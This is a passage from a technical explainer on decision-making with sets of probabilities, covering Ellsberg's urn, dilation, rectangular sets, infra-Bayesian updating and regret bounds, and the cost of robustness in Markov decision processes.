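Ellsberg's urn shows why the standard requirement is too strong for someone who compares worst cases. Mixing equal parts of a bet on black and a bet on yellow gives a bet on "black or yellow" at half the stakes, whose chance of winning is known exactly. Mixing red with yellow gives a bet whose chance of winning is still unknown. Mixing the bet on yellow into the bets on red and black can therefore reverse a preference for red over black, whereas mixing in a sure payoff cannot. The set of probabilities comes from the same mathematics as in Walley's theory. The axioms imply that the sure payoff a person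 considers as good as a bet, measured in utility, satisfies the three conditions for a coherent L, so it is the lower expectation for some set of probabilities.

Hill explains that maximin gives a complete ranking of the options but weakens the sure-thing principle, which maximality keeps while giving up the complete ranking. Under maximality, a person may have no preference between A and B without considering them equally good. If B paid 0.41, both would still be permissible, whereas a person who had considered them equally good would now choose B. In *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, Bradley defends this kind of incompleteness, arguing that under severe uncertainty rationality may do no more than rule out some options.

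Other rules are less cautious than maximin. Hill describes one, due to Leonid Hurwicz, that scores each option by α times its lowest expectation plus (1 − α) times its highest. Bet A then scores 0.7 − 0.4α, so it beats B if α is below 0.75. A guarantee, however, depends on the lowest expectation. If a bet must have an expected payoff of at least 0.4 under every distribution in the set, B qualifies and A does not, although the permissive rules allow A.

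### Dilation

The usual way to learn with a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. Walley connects this to betting. Suppose someone agrees to buy f at price c if O is observed, and the deal is called off otherwise. If the lower probability of O is above zero, the lower expectation of f after observing O is the price c at which the deal's lower expectation is zero.

Updating in this way can make a belief less precise whatever the person observes, an effect called dilation. Roger White made it prominent in philosophy in 2010 with an example like this one. A fair coin has landed, but nobody has seen the result. Separately, some event X has an entirely unknown probability q, between 0 and 1. An honest informant then reveals only whether the coin "matches" X, meaning that it landed heads and X occurred, or it landed tails and X did not occur.

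Before the report, heads has a probability of exactly 1/2. The probability of a match is q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which is also 1/2 whatever q is. By Bayes' rule,

P(heads | match) = (q/2)/(1/2) = q,
P(heads | no match) = ((1 − q)/2)/(1/2) = 1 − q.

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, either report widens the probability of heads from 1/2 to the whole interval [0, 1]. White objects that the report seems irrelevant to the coin, because the person knows nothing about X. The person also knows in advance that the probability of heads will become [0, 1] whichever report comes, so it seems the probability should already be [0, 1].

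Defenders reply that the report is irrelevant only if q is 1/2. Someone certain that X is true would treat a match as proof of heads, and someone certain that X is false would treat it as proof of tails. A person whose set includes both opinions has no grounds for ignoring the report. The two reports also lead to different beliefs, even though the interval for heads is the same. A match means that heads and X are both true or both false, and a mismatch means that exactly one is true. This is another case of a credal set containing information that its intervals leave out.

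This reply explains why the probabilities spread, but the spread can still lead someone to reject free information. Suppose a person who uses maximin must choose between a bet that pays 1 for heads and a sure payoff of 0.4. Without the report, the person chooses the bet, which has an expected payoff of 0.5. After either report, the bet's lower expectation is 0, so the person takes the 0.4. The person would therefore pay almost 0.1 not to hear the report, although in the standard theory free information never makes a decision worse on average.

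In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine two ways to avoid or reduce dilation. One is to change the updating rule, and the other is to allow only credal sets that cannot dilate.

Some sets also make learning impossible. If the probability of a hypothesis can be anything from 0 to 1, it can still be anything from 0 to 1 after any evidence short of proof. Such evidence doesn't change a probability of 0 or 1, and the updated probabilities in between still fill the whole interval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia and quotes Walley's response that a prior close to complete ignorance can still lead to reasonable conclusions. For example, suppose the interval is 0.1 to 0.9, and ten independent observations are each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The interval then becomes 0.991 to 0.9999.

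### When a plan stops looking best

In the coin example, a person who plans ahead would decide to bet on heads whatever the report is. This plan has an expected payoff of 0.5 for every q, while the worst-case expected payoff of any other plan is at most 0.4. But once the report arrives, maximin recommends taking the sure 0.4. Decision theorists call it dynamic inconsistency when the plan that was best beforehand is no longer best after an observation.

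The same thing can happen with Ellsberg's urn. A person using maximin at first prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Suppose the person then learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win, so the person has no reason to object to switching. If it isn't, the probability of red is between 1/3 and 1 and that of black is between 0 and 2/3, so the person now prefers "red or yellow" and would want to switch.

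In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider worked out which sets avoid the problem. Fix the order in which observations will arrive. A set of priors is rectangular for that order if it is always possible to take the probabilities of the observations from one member, and the probabilities of what follows each observation from any other members, and get a distribution that is also in the set. This is the same idea as rectangularity in robust decision processes, where nature can choose the worst probabilities separately in each state. With a rectangular set, the lower expectation of f can be computed backwards:

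L(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(o) × L(f | o),

where the sum is over the possible observations o, and L(f | o) is the lower expectation after observing o. If one plan has a lower expectation at least as high as another's after every observation, it therefore does beforehand too. A rectangular set also cannot dilate in the way the coin does. Since L(f) is an average of the values L(f | o), these cannot all be lower than L(f).

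A rectangular set cannot represent some things that people may know. In the urn, the probability that the ball is not yellow and the probability that a non-yellow ball is red each range from 1/3 to 1. A rectangular set has to allow every combination of the two, so the probability of red now ranges from 1/9 to 1, although exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. The lower probability of "black or yellow" falls from 2/3 to 0, while that of "red or yellow" stays at 1/3. The person now prefers "red or yellow" from the start, which is consistent but no longer matches Ellsberg's pattern. In the coin example, the smallest rectangular set allows any probability of heads from the beginning, so the person would take the sure 0.4 without waiting for the report.

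Rectangularity also rules out a single unknown probability that governs every toss of a coin, just as it does one slip probability shared by every state of a warehouse robot. Rectangular sets fit best when a separate unknown governs each stage. A set can also be rectangular for one order of observations but not for another.

Another solution is to choose a plan beforehand and keep to it. In the coin example, this guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5 under every distribution in the set. The worst-case guarantee for a robust policy likewise applies to the whole policy from the start. If the set isn't rectangular, an agent that recalculates the worst case halfway and switches policy may lose the guarantee. Infra-Bayesianism, the subject of the next section, changes the update rule so that later choices agree with the original plan.

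The permissive rules also have trouble with sequences of choices. Adam Elga (2010) imagined a person who is offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin with an entirely unknown bias. One bet loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, and the other does the reverse. Each bet on its own has an expectation between −10 and 15, depending on the coin's bias, so maximality and E-admissibility permit the person to refuse each one, even though accepting both wins 5 for certain.

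Elga concluded that degrees of belief should be precise, arguing that no decision rule for sets of probabilities could forbid refusing both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other philosophers found a rule that does, and that Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Maximin also forbids it if the person looks ahead. If they accept the first bet, they will accept the second too, because adding it turns a possible loss of 10 into a sure gain of 5. They should therefore accept the first. Bradley and Steele argue instead that a reasonable rule may permit refusing both.

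### Why not put a prior on the set?

A Bayesian can object that the set is unnecessary. Anyone who is unsure which distribution is right can give each one a weight μ(p) and use the average,

p*(X) = Σ μ(p) × p(X).

If every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally probable in Ellsberg's urn, the average probability of black is 1/3, the same as that of red, so there is no reason to prefer betting on red. Using a single prior also avoids dilation and keeps plans consistent.

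Defenders of imprecise probability answer that the weights are often arbitrary. Jake Chandler argues that anyone who uses a single prior to express ignorance of a quantity also claims knowledge of closely related quantities. Suppose ice takes between one and two hours to fall one kilometre through a cloud. The probability that it takes more than an hour and a half is 1/2 if all times are equally probable, but 1/3 if all speeds between 0.5 and 1 kilometre per hour are equally probable. Someone who knows nothing more has no reason to choose one distribution over the other, and a credal set can contain both.

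Averaging also stops the choice from depending on whether the chances are known. Bayesians reply that whether they are known still affects how beliefs change with evidence. After ten heads in a row, the probability of another is still 1/2 for a coin known to be fair, but 11/12 for a coin whose bias could equally well have been anything. The difference is real, but it doesn't affect a single bet made before the first toss, so it can't justify preferring the fair coin there. One could instead use the weights to, for example, penalise bets whose expected payoff varies a lot between distributions. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a rule that allows Ellsberg's choices would depart from the standard theory as much as a credal set does.

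Jon Williamson argues further that if a single probability is too precise, so are the exact edges of a set, and it's unclear why one should stop at sets and not go on to sets of sets. The encyclopedia's answer is that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. Sets also have an advantage when the goal is a guarantee. Someone unsure where the edge of a set belongs can make the set larger, and the resulting lower expectation will still be a valid lower bound, though a more cautious one. An error in a single prior is unsafe for some bets, whichever direction it goes in.

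## How does infra-Bayesianism learn when no hypothesis describes the world exactly?

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it for agents that can never describe their environment exactly. The theory takes credal sets and the worst-case rule from imprecise probability, and adds an update rule under which the agent keeps to its original plan and bounds on how fast an agent can learn which sets are true.

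### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over hypotheses, each a complete model of the environment. If the true environment has a positive prior probability, a condition learning theorists call realizability, the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities, at least for the policy it follows. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, explains that without realizability the predictions may never become accurate.

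Suppose a learner watches coin flips and assumes that they are independent, with a fixed bias, and that every bias is equally likely at first. After h heads in n flips, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) that the next flip lands heads, which is Laplace's rule of succession. Now suppose the flips go one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The estimate then swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. At the end of each long run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that will not appear at all in the next run.

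In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argues that no agent in the real world can have a hypothesis that describes the world exactly. An agent has to compute with many hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent. But the world contains the agent, and perhaps other agents that are more complex, so none of the hypotheses can be exact. A Bayesian agent therefore has what Kosoy calls a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

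A commenter on Gelb's essay objected that a learner can sometimes identify a rule that it cannot compute. Suppose one rule labels each graph with the size of its largest clique, a group of vertices that are all joined to each other, and another uses the size of the largest group with no joined vertices. Both labels are hard to compute for large graphs, but the learner can distinguish the rules by asking for the label of a graph in which all n vertices are joined, which is n under the clique rule and 1 under the other. According to a reply in the same discussion, the objection is correct but such cases are contrived, and it is extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. This argument rests on plausibility rather than proof, but it is strong for agents that act in the physical world.

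### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Appel and Kosoy (writing as Diffractor and Vanessa) proposed that an agent should aim to learn some properties of its environment without learning all of it. One of their examples is a sequence in which every other bit is 0. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions with that property, which places no condition on the remaining bits.

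A hypothesis can also involve some randomness, for example that the even-numbered bits are fair coin flips, with the odd-numbered bits left open. This hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which each even-numbered bit is 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the earlier bits were. The odd-numbered bits may be constant, random, or the output of a computation far too large for the agent to run.

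Suppose that before each bit the agent can pay 0.4 for a ticket that returns 1 if the bit is 1. A ticket for an even-numbered bit gains 0.1 on average under every distribution in the set. A ticket for an odd-numbered bit loses 0.4 in the worst case. The agent therefore gets the best guarantee by buying tickets only for even-numbered bits, which gives an expected gain of 5 over 100 bits.

A Bayesian agent must also assign probabilities to the odd bits. Suppose it estimates them with Laplace's rule and buys a ticket whenever its estimate is above 0.4. If each odd bit happens to be 1 exactly when the agent doesn't buy, the agent buys 30 of the 50 odd tickets and loses 0.4 on each. Its expected result over 100 bits is then 5 − 12 = −7. Anything in the environment that can run the agent's rule can produce such a sequence. None of the agent's hypotheses describes it, because they all assume the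 odd bits have a fixed bias.

### Affine measures

To avoid the dynamic inconsistency that Bayes' rule can cause with credal sets, infra-Bayesianism attaches two numbers to each distribution. An affine measure, or a-measure, is a pair

a = (λμ, b),

where μ is a probability distribution over histories of actions and observations, λ ≥ 0 is a scale and b ≥ 0 is an offset. If f gives the reward for each history, the a-measure assigns it the value

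a(f) = λE_μ[f] + b.

An infradistribution Ψ is a set of a-measures, and its lower expectation is

L_Ψ(f) = inf of a(f) over all a in Ψ.

A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0. In general, λ tracks the probability of the observations so far under μ, and b tracks the reward expected in branches that the observations have ruled out. The full theory requires the set to be closed and convex. It also adds to the set a-measures that never change the minimum, so that two infradistributions are equal whenever all their lower expectations match.

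### An update that keeps to the plan

Suppose the agent observes an event. Let L be 1 for histories in which the event happens and 0 for all others, and let g be the reward that the agent's plan earns in each history. The update changes every a-measure as follows:

(λμ, b) becomes (λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)g]).

Here μL is μ restricted to the histories that are still possible. This update adds the expected reward from the rest of μ to the offset, whereas Bayes' rule would discard that part of μ.

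An example from Diffractor and Vanessa shows what the offset does. An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then says "heads" or "tails". Two environments are possible, with no probabilities assigned to them. In COPY, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

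| Answer after heads | Answer after tails | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan that doesn't randomise is to say "tails" every time. Suppose the coin lands heads. This had probability 1/2 in both environments, so both remain after updating by Bayes' rule. Each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so each answer has a worst case of 0, and the agent has no reason to keep to its plan.

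With the infra-Bayesian update, λ is 0.5 in both environments. The offset is 0.5 in COPY, where the plan would have earned 1 after tails, and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, where it would have earned 0.5. The agent then compares

"heads": min(0.5 × 1 + 0.5, 0.5 × 0 + 0.25) = 0.25,
"tails": min(0.5 × 0 + 0.5, 0.5 × 1 + 0.25) = 0.5.

These are the worst cases that the two plans had at the start, so the agent says "tails". The worst cases stay the same in every problem of this kind, because the update only moves part of each total from the expectation into the offset. A final step rescales the values so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. In the example, it subtracts 0.25 from each value and divides by 0.5, which doesn't affect the ranking.

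Rectangular sets also keep plans consistent, but only by restricting what an agent can believe. The infra-Bayesian update works for any credal set, but it makes the agent's best action depend on what the agent would have done after a different observation. If it had planned to say "heads" after tails, the offsets would be 0 and 0.25, and "heads" would be the better answer after heads too. Kosoy points out on AXRP that the update therefore depends on the agent's utility function and policy, whereas Bayes' rule depends on neither. If there is only one a-measure, the offset adds the same constant to every option, and the agent acts exactly like a Bayesian.

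### Learning which sets are true

An infra-Bayesian agent can have a prior over many hypotheses, each of which is a set of possible environments. To value a plan, the agent finds the plan's worst-case expected reward within each hypothesis, then averages these rewards using the prior weights, as a Bayesian would.

In the ticket example, suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.9 to the hypothesis that leaves the odd bits open and 0.1 to a stronger hypothesis, under which the even bits are fair and the odd bits are always 1. Under the stronger hypothesis, buying odd tickets until one loses gains 30 over 50 odd bits. Under the weaker one, the worst case is that the first ticket loses, and the agent loses 0.4. The plan adds 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 2.64 to the agent's value, so the agent buys odd tickets for as long as they win.

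Learning theory measures success by regret, the difference between a benchmark and what the agent earns. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use the best guarantee available under a true hypothesis as the benchmark. In each round, the agent takes an action a, observes an outcome o and receives a reward r(a, o) between 0 and 1. A model M gives each action a convex set M(a) of distributions over outcomes, and f_M(a) is the lowest expected reward over M(a). The regret of policy π over T rounds is

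Reg(π, M, T) = max of {T × max over a of f_M(a) − expected total reward of π},

where the outer maximum is over all environments that always choose their distributions from M(a). The environment may choose differently each time, depending on everything that has happened so far. In the ticket example, buying odd tickets until one loses has a regret of at most 0.4 under the weaker hypothesis, however many bits there are, and no regret under the stronger one.

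This benchmark is lower than the usual one for adversarial environments, which is the best single action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose it because earlier work had found robust decision processes in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. The agent can still benefit when the environment is more favorable than the worst case, because several models can be true at once, and an agent with low regret against all of them gets at least roughly the reward that the strongest true model guarantees.

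### Regret bounds for imprecise bandits

A bandit problem is a repeated choice between actions, called arms, that have no lasting effect on the environment. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives each arm a fixed but unknown credal set of outcome distributions. One example is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. The average number of evening trips out of one neighbourhood is constant, but nobody can predict how they divide between the road to the beach and the road to the cinema. In the worst case, everyone takes whichever road has the longer wait.

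Standard bandit theories don't cover this example. Stochastic theories require a fixed distribution for each setting of the lights. Adversarial theories can handle infinitely many settings only if the reward depends on the setting in a regular way, for example linearly, but drivers may abruptly change their habits when a red light gets slightly longer.

Kosoy's algorithm, called IUCB, works as follows:

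1. Keep a set of hypotheses that the outcomes so far have not ruled out.
2. Find the hypothesis in this set with the highest guaranteed reward, and play its best arm repeatedly.
3. Once the average outcome is precise enough to shrink the set substantially, remove the hypotheses that disagree with it, and return to step 2.

The algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, choosing the remaining one that guarantees the most reward. It is pessimistic about what happens under that hypothesis, so it plans for the worst case. If the outcomes agree with the chosen hypothesis, the agent gets at least the guaranteed reward, which is no less than the true hypothesis guarantees. If they disagree, the agent can eliminate hypotheses.

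The main theorem is for hypotheses that consist of linear equations for the average outcome, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average 0.6". It bounds the regret over T rounds by

Õ(R × S⁻¹ × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √T + D_Z² × C),

where Õ means that the formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The other quantities are:

- *D_Z* is the dimension of the space of parameters that describes the hypotheses.
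- *D_W* is the number of independent equations that a hypothesis contains for each arm.
- *C* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards.
- *R* is the largest norm of a hypothesis's parameter vector, in a norm derived from the equations. It behaves like a condition number, which measures how much small errors can grow.
- *S* measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the edge of the space of possible outcomes. For a point that solves the equations but lies outside that space, take its distance from the space and divide it by its distance from the nearest solution inside. S is the smallest such ratio over all arms and hypotheses.

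The average regret per round falls in proportion to 1/√T, so it takes 100 times as many rounds to reduce it to a tenth. Learning can be much faster if there is a positive gap g. This means that whenever a wrong hypothesis with at least as high a guarantee recommends a poor arm, the average outcomes it allows for that arm are at least g away from those the true hypothesis allows. The regret is then at most

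Õ(R² × S⁻² × D_W^(5/3) × D_Z⁴ × (ln T)/g + D_Z² × C).

Kosoy also proves lower bounds, which show that any regret bound proportional to √T must depend on D_Z, R and S. Partial knowledge often takes the form of an inequality, such as "at least 60% of patients recover". For one family of problems that come arbitrarily close to inequalities in D dimensions, the lower bounds show that the regret of any algorithm grows at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)). With 21 dimensions, this is T^0.9, which is close to the linear regret of an agent that learns nothing.

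### Regret bounds for general models

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to any class of models. An action can be a whole policy for one episode, so the theory also covers agents whose actions have consequences within an episode. One example is a household robot that can predict objects with ordinary probabilities but can only describe people with a set of distributions.

The method separates forecasting from choosing actions. The forecasts come from a simulated prediction market with one bettor for each model. A bettor makes money on average if its model is true and the market's forecast lies outside the model's set. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can hold more than this total, so the forecasts cannot keep falling outside the set of a true model. Another bettor profits when the forecasts overestimate rewards, which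 limits overoptimism in the same way.

For a class 𝓗 of models, the regret is at most

2T × dec_ε(𝓗) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here β limits the total error of the forecasts, α limits the total amount by which they overestimate rewards, and each limit fails with probability at most δ. The error in each round is the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how different two distributions are) between the forecast and the nearest distribution in the true model's set. For a finite number of models |𝓗|, β is ln(2|𝓗|/δ). With 1,000 models and δ = 0.01, β is about 12, regardless of the number of rounds.

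The remaining term, dec_ε(𝓗), is the decision-estimation coefficient. It is roughly the largest regret that a model close to the agent's forecast can cause when the agent spreads its actions in the best possible way given that forecast. A model is close if its expected squared distance from the forecast is at most ε². The agent's observations would hardly reveal which of the close models is true. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the forecasting errors grow more slowly than T, the agent's average regret falls to zero. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^q for any q less than 1.

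For Kosoy's linear bandits, this theory gives a bound of Õ(D_Z × (S⁻¹ + 1) × R × √(D_W × T)), which reduces the dependence on the number of parameters from D_Z² to D_Z. For robust decision processes with n states, k actions and H steps per episode, the regret over T episodes is at most Õ(H√(n³kT)). The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), so the new one is lower when T is large enough. With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, T must exceed n⁷k, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T.

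### Environments that depend on the policy

Some environments respond to an agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1. A reliable predictor has already put $10 in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes yields $1 more, but agents who take only the opaque box end up richer.

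Ordinary environment models cannot represent the predictor directly, because they respond to actions, not policies. Diffractor and Vanessa get around this with the Nirvana trick. The hypothesis contains one environment for each possible prediction, and if the agent's action falsifies the prediction, the agent receives an infinite reward. The agent will never observe anything that contradicts this assumption, because the predictor is never wrong. Taking only the opaque box pays $10 in one environment and infinity in the other, so the worst case is $10. Taking both boxes pays $1 in one and infinity in the other, so the worst case is $1. An agent that chooses by worst case therefore takes only the opaque box.

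The trick fails if nothing would ever expose a false prediction. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the first one behind on seeing the second one full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, the agent finds the second box empty, and what it would have done with a full one is never tested. The worst case is then an empty box, whatever the agent's policy. Kosoy explains on AXRP that the theory works again if there is some small probability that the box is full regardless. An agent can create a similar effect by acting randomly now and then, but Kosoy calls this "a little hacky". *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* develops a later treatment that replaces ordinary probability distributions with measures that may add up to less than 1.

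### A first working agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It stores only the a-measures that can determine a minimum, much as a program can store a polygon by its corners. At each step, it computes the lower expectation of every policy on a fixed list, follows the best policy and updates the a-measures. With a single a-measure, it behaved identically to a Bayesian agent in four bandit problems, as the theory predicts.

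In another test, one arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and a second arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process picks new probabilities each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.4 per round. Its expected loss relative to the better arm is at most 0.3 per round, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first arm can lose 0.5, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. The comparison is weak because the Bayesian agents put all their prior probability on one corner of the allowed range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also lead to the second arm.

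A harder test has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often also rarely causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents start with a fixed one. The table gives the total regret for agents that always choose the arm with the higher estimated value.

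| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a very bad prior, but no better than one with an accurate prior. Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent explores by acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis, barely helped when the prior was wrong, with a median regret of 595. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did much worse than the Bayesian ones. Each pull of the poorer arm added 0.4 to its regret there, so it chose that arm 99 times to reach a regret of 39.6.

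The agent also chose the best policy in Newcomb's problem at every level of predictor accuracy. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, taking only the opaque box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. Taking both is better only if the accuracy is below 55%. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. Any program that computed each policy's average reward from the same description would have made the same choices. The result shows that the software can represent an environment that depends on the policy, but it doesn't show that the agent can discover such an environment.

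The implementation only handles problems with finitely many outcomes, few hypotheses and no states, so an action cannot change the situation the agent faces next. Aryal and colleagues add that the agent's regret still grows linearly with time T, whereas Kosoy and Appel's algorithms have regret proportional to √T in theory.

### Does planning for the worst paralyse the agent?

Almost any action could end badly under some distribution, so an agent that planned for the worst of all distributions might never act. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by finding the worst case within each hypothesis and taking a weighted average over hypotheses. An action is worth trying if a hypothesis with enough weight limits the harm the action can do. In the ticket example, a weight of 0.1 was enough for the agent to try the odd tickets, although they lose in the worst case under the hypothesis it considers much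 more likely.

That reply assumes that mistakes do little harm. If a losing odd ticket cost 1,000, the same plan would change the agent's value by 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −897. The agent would never buy an odd ticket, so it would never learn that the odd bits are always 1. Similarly, in the experiment with mostly safe worlds, the agent avoided a trap that usually did not exist. Kosoy notes on AXRP that optimality guarantees in learning theory usually assume that the agent can't do irreversible damage. Where it can, an infra-Bayesian agent may stay cautious forever, and whether that is a fault depends on whether the danger is real.

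### Must some hypothesis still be true?

The regret bounds apply only to models that the environment obeys, so infra-Bayesianism still needs a true hypothesis. It makes this need easier to meet, because a hypothesis can be true without being complete, and a doubtful one can be weakened. For example, widening the probability of each even bit from exactly 1/2 to anything between 0.49 and 0.51 lowers the guaranteed gain per even ticket only from 0.1 to 0.09. Appel and Kosoy also widen models in a proof, where they replace an infinite class of models with finitely many slightly enlarged ones.

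Another approach is to keep exact models and add a term to the regret bound that grows with how far they are from the true environment. Appel and Kosoy object that this usually requires a model to be approximately right in every state, whereas realistic approximations tend to fail badly outside some region. A set-valued hypothesis can leave the environment's behavior outside that region unspecified.

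A hypothesis can also be too weak to be useful. If it contains all distributions, the most the agent can guarantee in the ticket example is 0, by buying nothing. The theory therefore depends on the world having properties that are simple enough for the agent to represent and strong enough to be worth exploiting. Diffractor and Vanessa state this as an assumption. The regret bounds do not determine which properties to include.

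## How much performance does a guarantee across models give up?

Covering more models usually weakens a guarantee, and the loss takes three forms. The computed bound may understate the policy's true worst-case performance. The policy may do worse in the likely models than one designed for those models alone. Sometimes no policy meets the specification in every model, so the operator has to do without the system.

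The machine with retries shows the last two. Its slow procedure guarantees a success probability of 0.82, against 0.80 for the fast operation, but choosing it loses 5.5 percentage points if the nominal model is right. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) calls this loss in the nominal scenario the "price of robustness". If the specification requires a success probability of 0.85, no policy can guarantee it, and the machine stays off even though the fast operation would meet the requirement in the nominal model.

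The harm from refusing to act depends on the situation. An idle machine may lose a day's output, while an untreated patient may die. Doing nothing is also a policy whose results may vary between models, so it needs the same scrutiny as any other.

Unlike the other two sources of lost performance, a loose bound adds no protection. It only makes the computation easier, and it can cause a refusal that the true worst case would not justify.

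### Probabilities that move in opposite directions

Suppose a task has two steps, which succeed with probabilities p and 1 − p, where p is an unknown number from 0.4 to 0.6. For example, a valve may have a slight bias that helps it open but makes it harder to close. The probability that both steps succeed is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls to its true worst case of 0.24 at either end of the range.

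A rectangular set lets the probabilities for each state vary independently, so it also includes a model where both steps succeed with probability 0.4. The bound falls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the specification requires a success probability of at least 0.2, the task meets the requirement, but the rectangular computation rejects it.

The error grows with the length of the task. Over five such pairs of steps, the true worst case is 0.24⁵ (about 0.00080), which is 7.6 times the rectangular bound of 0.16⁵ (about 0.00010). The wrapping effect in reachability analysis also comes from including combinations that cannot occur. Control theory uses the structured singular value to exclude such combinations.

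Ignoring a link between probabilities doesn't always loosen the bound. If both steps succeeded with probability p, the true worst case would be 0.16, the same as the rectangular bound. The link matters here because a value of p that is bad for one step is good for the other.

### An adversary that can choose again

The bound also depends on whether the model stays the same over time. At Grand-Clément's fork, with a reward of 1 for each visit to the good state and a discount factor of 0.9, the best guarantees are:

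| What the decision maker can rely on | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| Knows which branch is good | 4.74 |
| The good branch is unknown but never changes | 4.29 |
| The good branch may change before every visit | 2.37 |

Not knowing which branch is good lowers performance by only 0.45, because the decision maker finds out on the first visit. If nature can swap the branches before every visit, the decision maker learns nothing useful from past visits and can do no better than toss a coin each time.

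Letting the model change over time can greatly weaken a bound, even when there are no decisions to make. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a process moves between two states and earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. The probability that the next state is the first one is unknown, but it is the same from both states. If this probability is fixed over time, the expected return from the first state is at least 4.99 at a discount factor of 0.9. If it can change at every step, the process may switch states every time, so the worst-case return is 0.

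Grand-Clément proves that, for a policy without memory, letting nature choose the model again after seeing each state gives the same worst case as replacing the set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Robust value iteration therefore gives the right answer for an environment that can change this freely, but it may be much too pessimistic for a robot with a permanently worn wheel.

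However, wrongly assuming that the model is fixed can greatly reduce the guaranteed performance. At the fork, a policy that tosses a coin once and then commits to the branch that seems good guarantees 4.29 if the branches never change, but only 0.45 if they can. Tossing a coin at every visit guarantees 2.37 in both cases.

Policies with equal guarantees can also perform differently. If the left branch leads to the good state with probability p and the right branch with probability 1 − p, where p is fixed but can be any value from 0 to 1, the best guarantee is 2.37, even with memory. Tossing a coin at every visit earns exactly 2.37 for every p. The policy that commits after one visit also earns at least 2.37, but it earns 3.60 if p is 0.9. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* proposes choosing among policies with the best guarantee by how well they do when the environment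 is not adversarial. This reduces the performance given up for robustness without weakening the guarantee.

### What factor models can and cannot recover

Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, tried to make guarantees less cautious by linking the transition probabilities of different states. One of their examples is a patient whose genetics affect how an illness develops at every stage, so that an error in one estimated probability should come with related errors in others. Their factor model writes every transition distribution as a mixture of a few distributions, called factors:

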